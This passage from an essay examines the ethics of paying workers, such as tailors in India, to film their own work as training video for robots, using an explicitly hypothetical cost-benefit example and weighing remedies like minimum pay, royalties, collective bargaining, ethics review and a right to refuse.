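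The robots also have to work well enough. In June 2026, Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that robots usually folded a T-shirt successfully 70 to 80% of the time, which was too low for his industrial partners. This gives workers some time, though nobody knows how much.

About 600 million Indians are working or looking for work. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University in India, told NPR that those who lose their jobs would need retraining and new occupations, and he doubted that policy could adapt quickly enough.

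#### Why one refusal changes so little

If one of the roughly 14,200 workers in Egocentric-100K had refused, the collection would have shrunk by 0.007%, and the company could easily have found someone else.

A simplified example shows why people may agree to something that leaves them all worse off. Suppose 14,200 people in one trade can each earn $17 by recording for seven hours. Together, their videos raise the chance of a robot taking all their jobs by 50 percentage points, and each person would lose $5,400, or five years of Kirubakaran's pay. If every video contributes equally, one person's decision to record increases her own expected loss by

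$5,400 × 0.5 ÷ 14,200 = $0.19.

She gains $17 at a cost of 19 cents, so it makes sense for her to record. But if everyone does the same, each person gains $17 and faces an expected loss of $2,700.

The numbers are invented, and the real effect of footage on jobs is unknown. The problem remains even if the effect is much smaller, because each contributor receives the whole payment for her video while everyone in the trade shares the losses. Explaining the risks to her more carefully doesn't change this. A refusal by all 14,200 wouldn't stop the robot either if the company could film the same work in another country.

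A company doesn't necessarily wrong tailors by inventing a machine that sews. Cheaper clothes benefit many people, including the poor, and few believe anyone has a right to do the same job forever. Tailors have a stronger complaint when the company uses their skill to build the machine and leaves them to bear the losses.

### Which remedies would help?

A minimum rate would reduce exploitation if it covered rejected footage and preparation time. Xiao Ran's salaried job in Chongqing comes close to this, although it has a quota of accepted hours.

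A minimum pay rate would probably work better in factories than on apps. A factory or its data supplier is often the only buyer for a tailor's footage, so it may have room to pay more and still make a profit. An app company that already competes for contributors might respond to a higher rate in India by recruiting elsewhere. Micro1, for example, has contributors in 71 countries, according to Yang. A company that needs video of American kitchens has less freedom to recruit in other countries.

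Contributors could also receive royalties, a share of what their footage eventually earns. The amount per person might be small. If a robot company set aside $1 million, it could pay about $10 for each hour of video in Egocentric-100K. The same sum would pay 19 cents an hour if spread over 5.2 million hours, the rough upper estimate for Index's first four months.

Royalties would require companies to track whose videos they use, and a free release such as Egocentric-100K generates no revenue to share. Awign already offers to share revenue with employers and could do the same with the people wearing the cameras.

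Workers who bargain collectively can ask for things that one person can't, such as a retraining fund or a ban on using the footage to rank employees. They also have more power to refuse. Instawork has more than seven million workers in its network, according to Kava, so Nagraj had little leverage on his own.

The tailors near Delhi resisted informally by taking off their cameras and spoiling the recordings, but they did not negotiate. Arab News reports that India's oldest trade union has said using workers to build automation tools adds to existing exploitation. Home contributors may be even harder to organise than factory workers, because they work alone and may live in different countries.

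Companies could submit their projects to an outside ethics committee, as many of Ego4D's university teams did. The committee could check the privacy risks, as Emanuel's argument requires, and make sure that people can refuse.

An ethics committee might still ignore the effect on jobs, because US federal research rules tell these committees not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A committee that followed this rule could approve a project that was safe for the tailors who took part, even if robots trained on the video later put them out of work.

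A right to refuse without loss directly addresses coercion. Indiana University let people in Ego-Exo4D have their videos destroyed and keep the money. This right is harder to guarantee in a factory, where a supervisor can see who isn't wearing a camera.

A factory could give the recordings to an outside organisation and let workers privately ask it to delete theirs. The factory's payment would have to stay the same however many workers asked, because otherwise its supervisors would have a financial reason to discourage them from asking.
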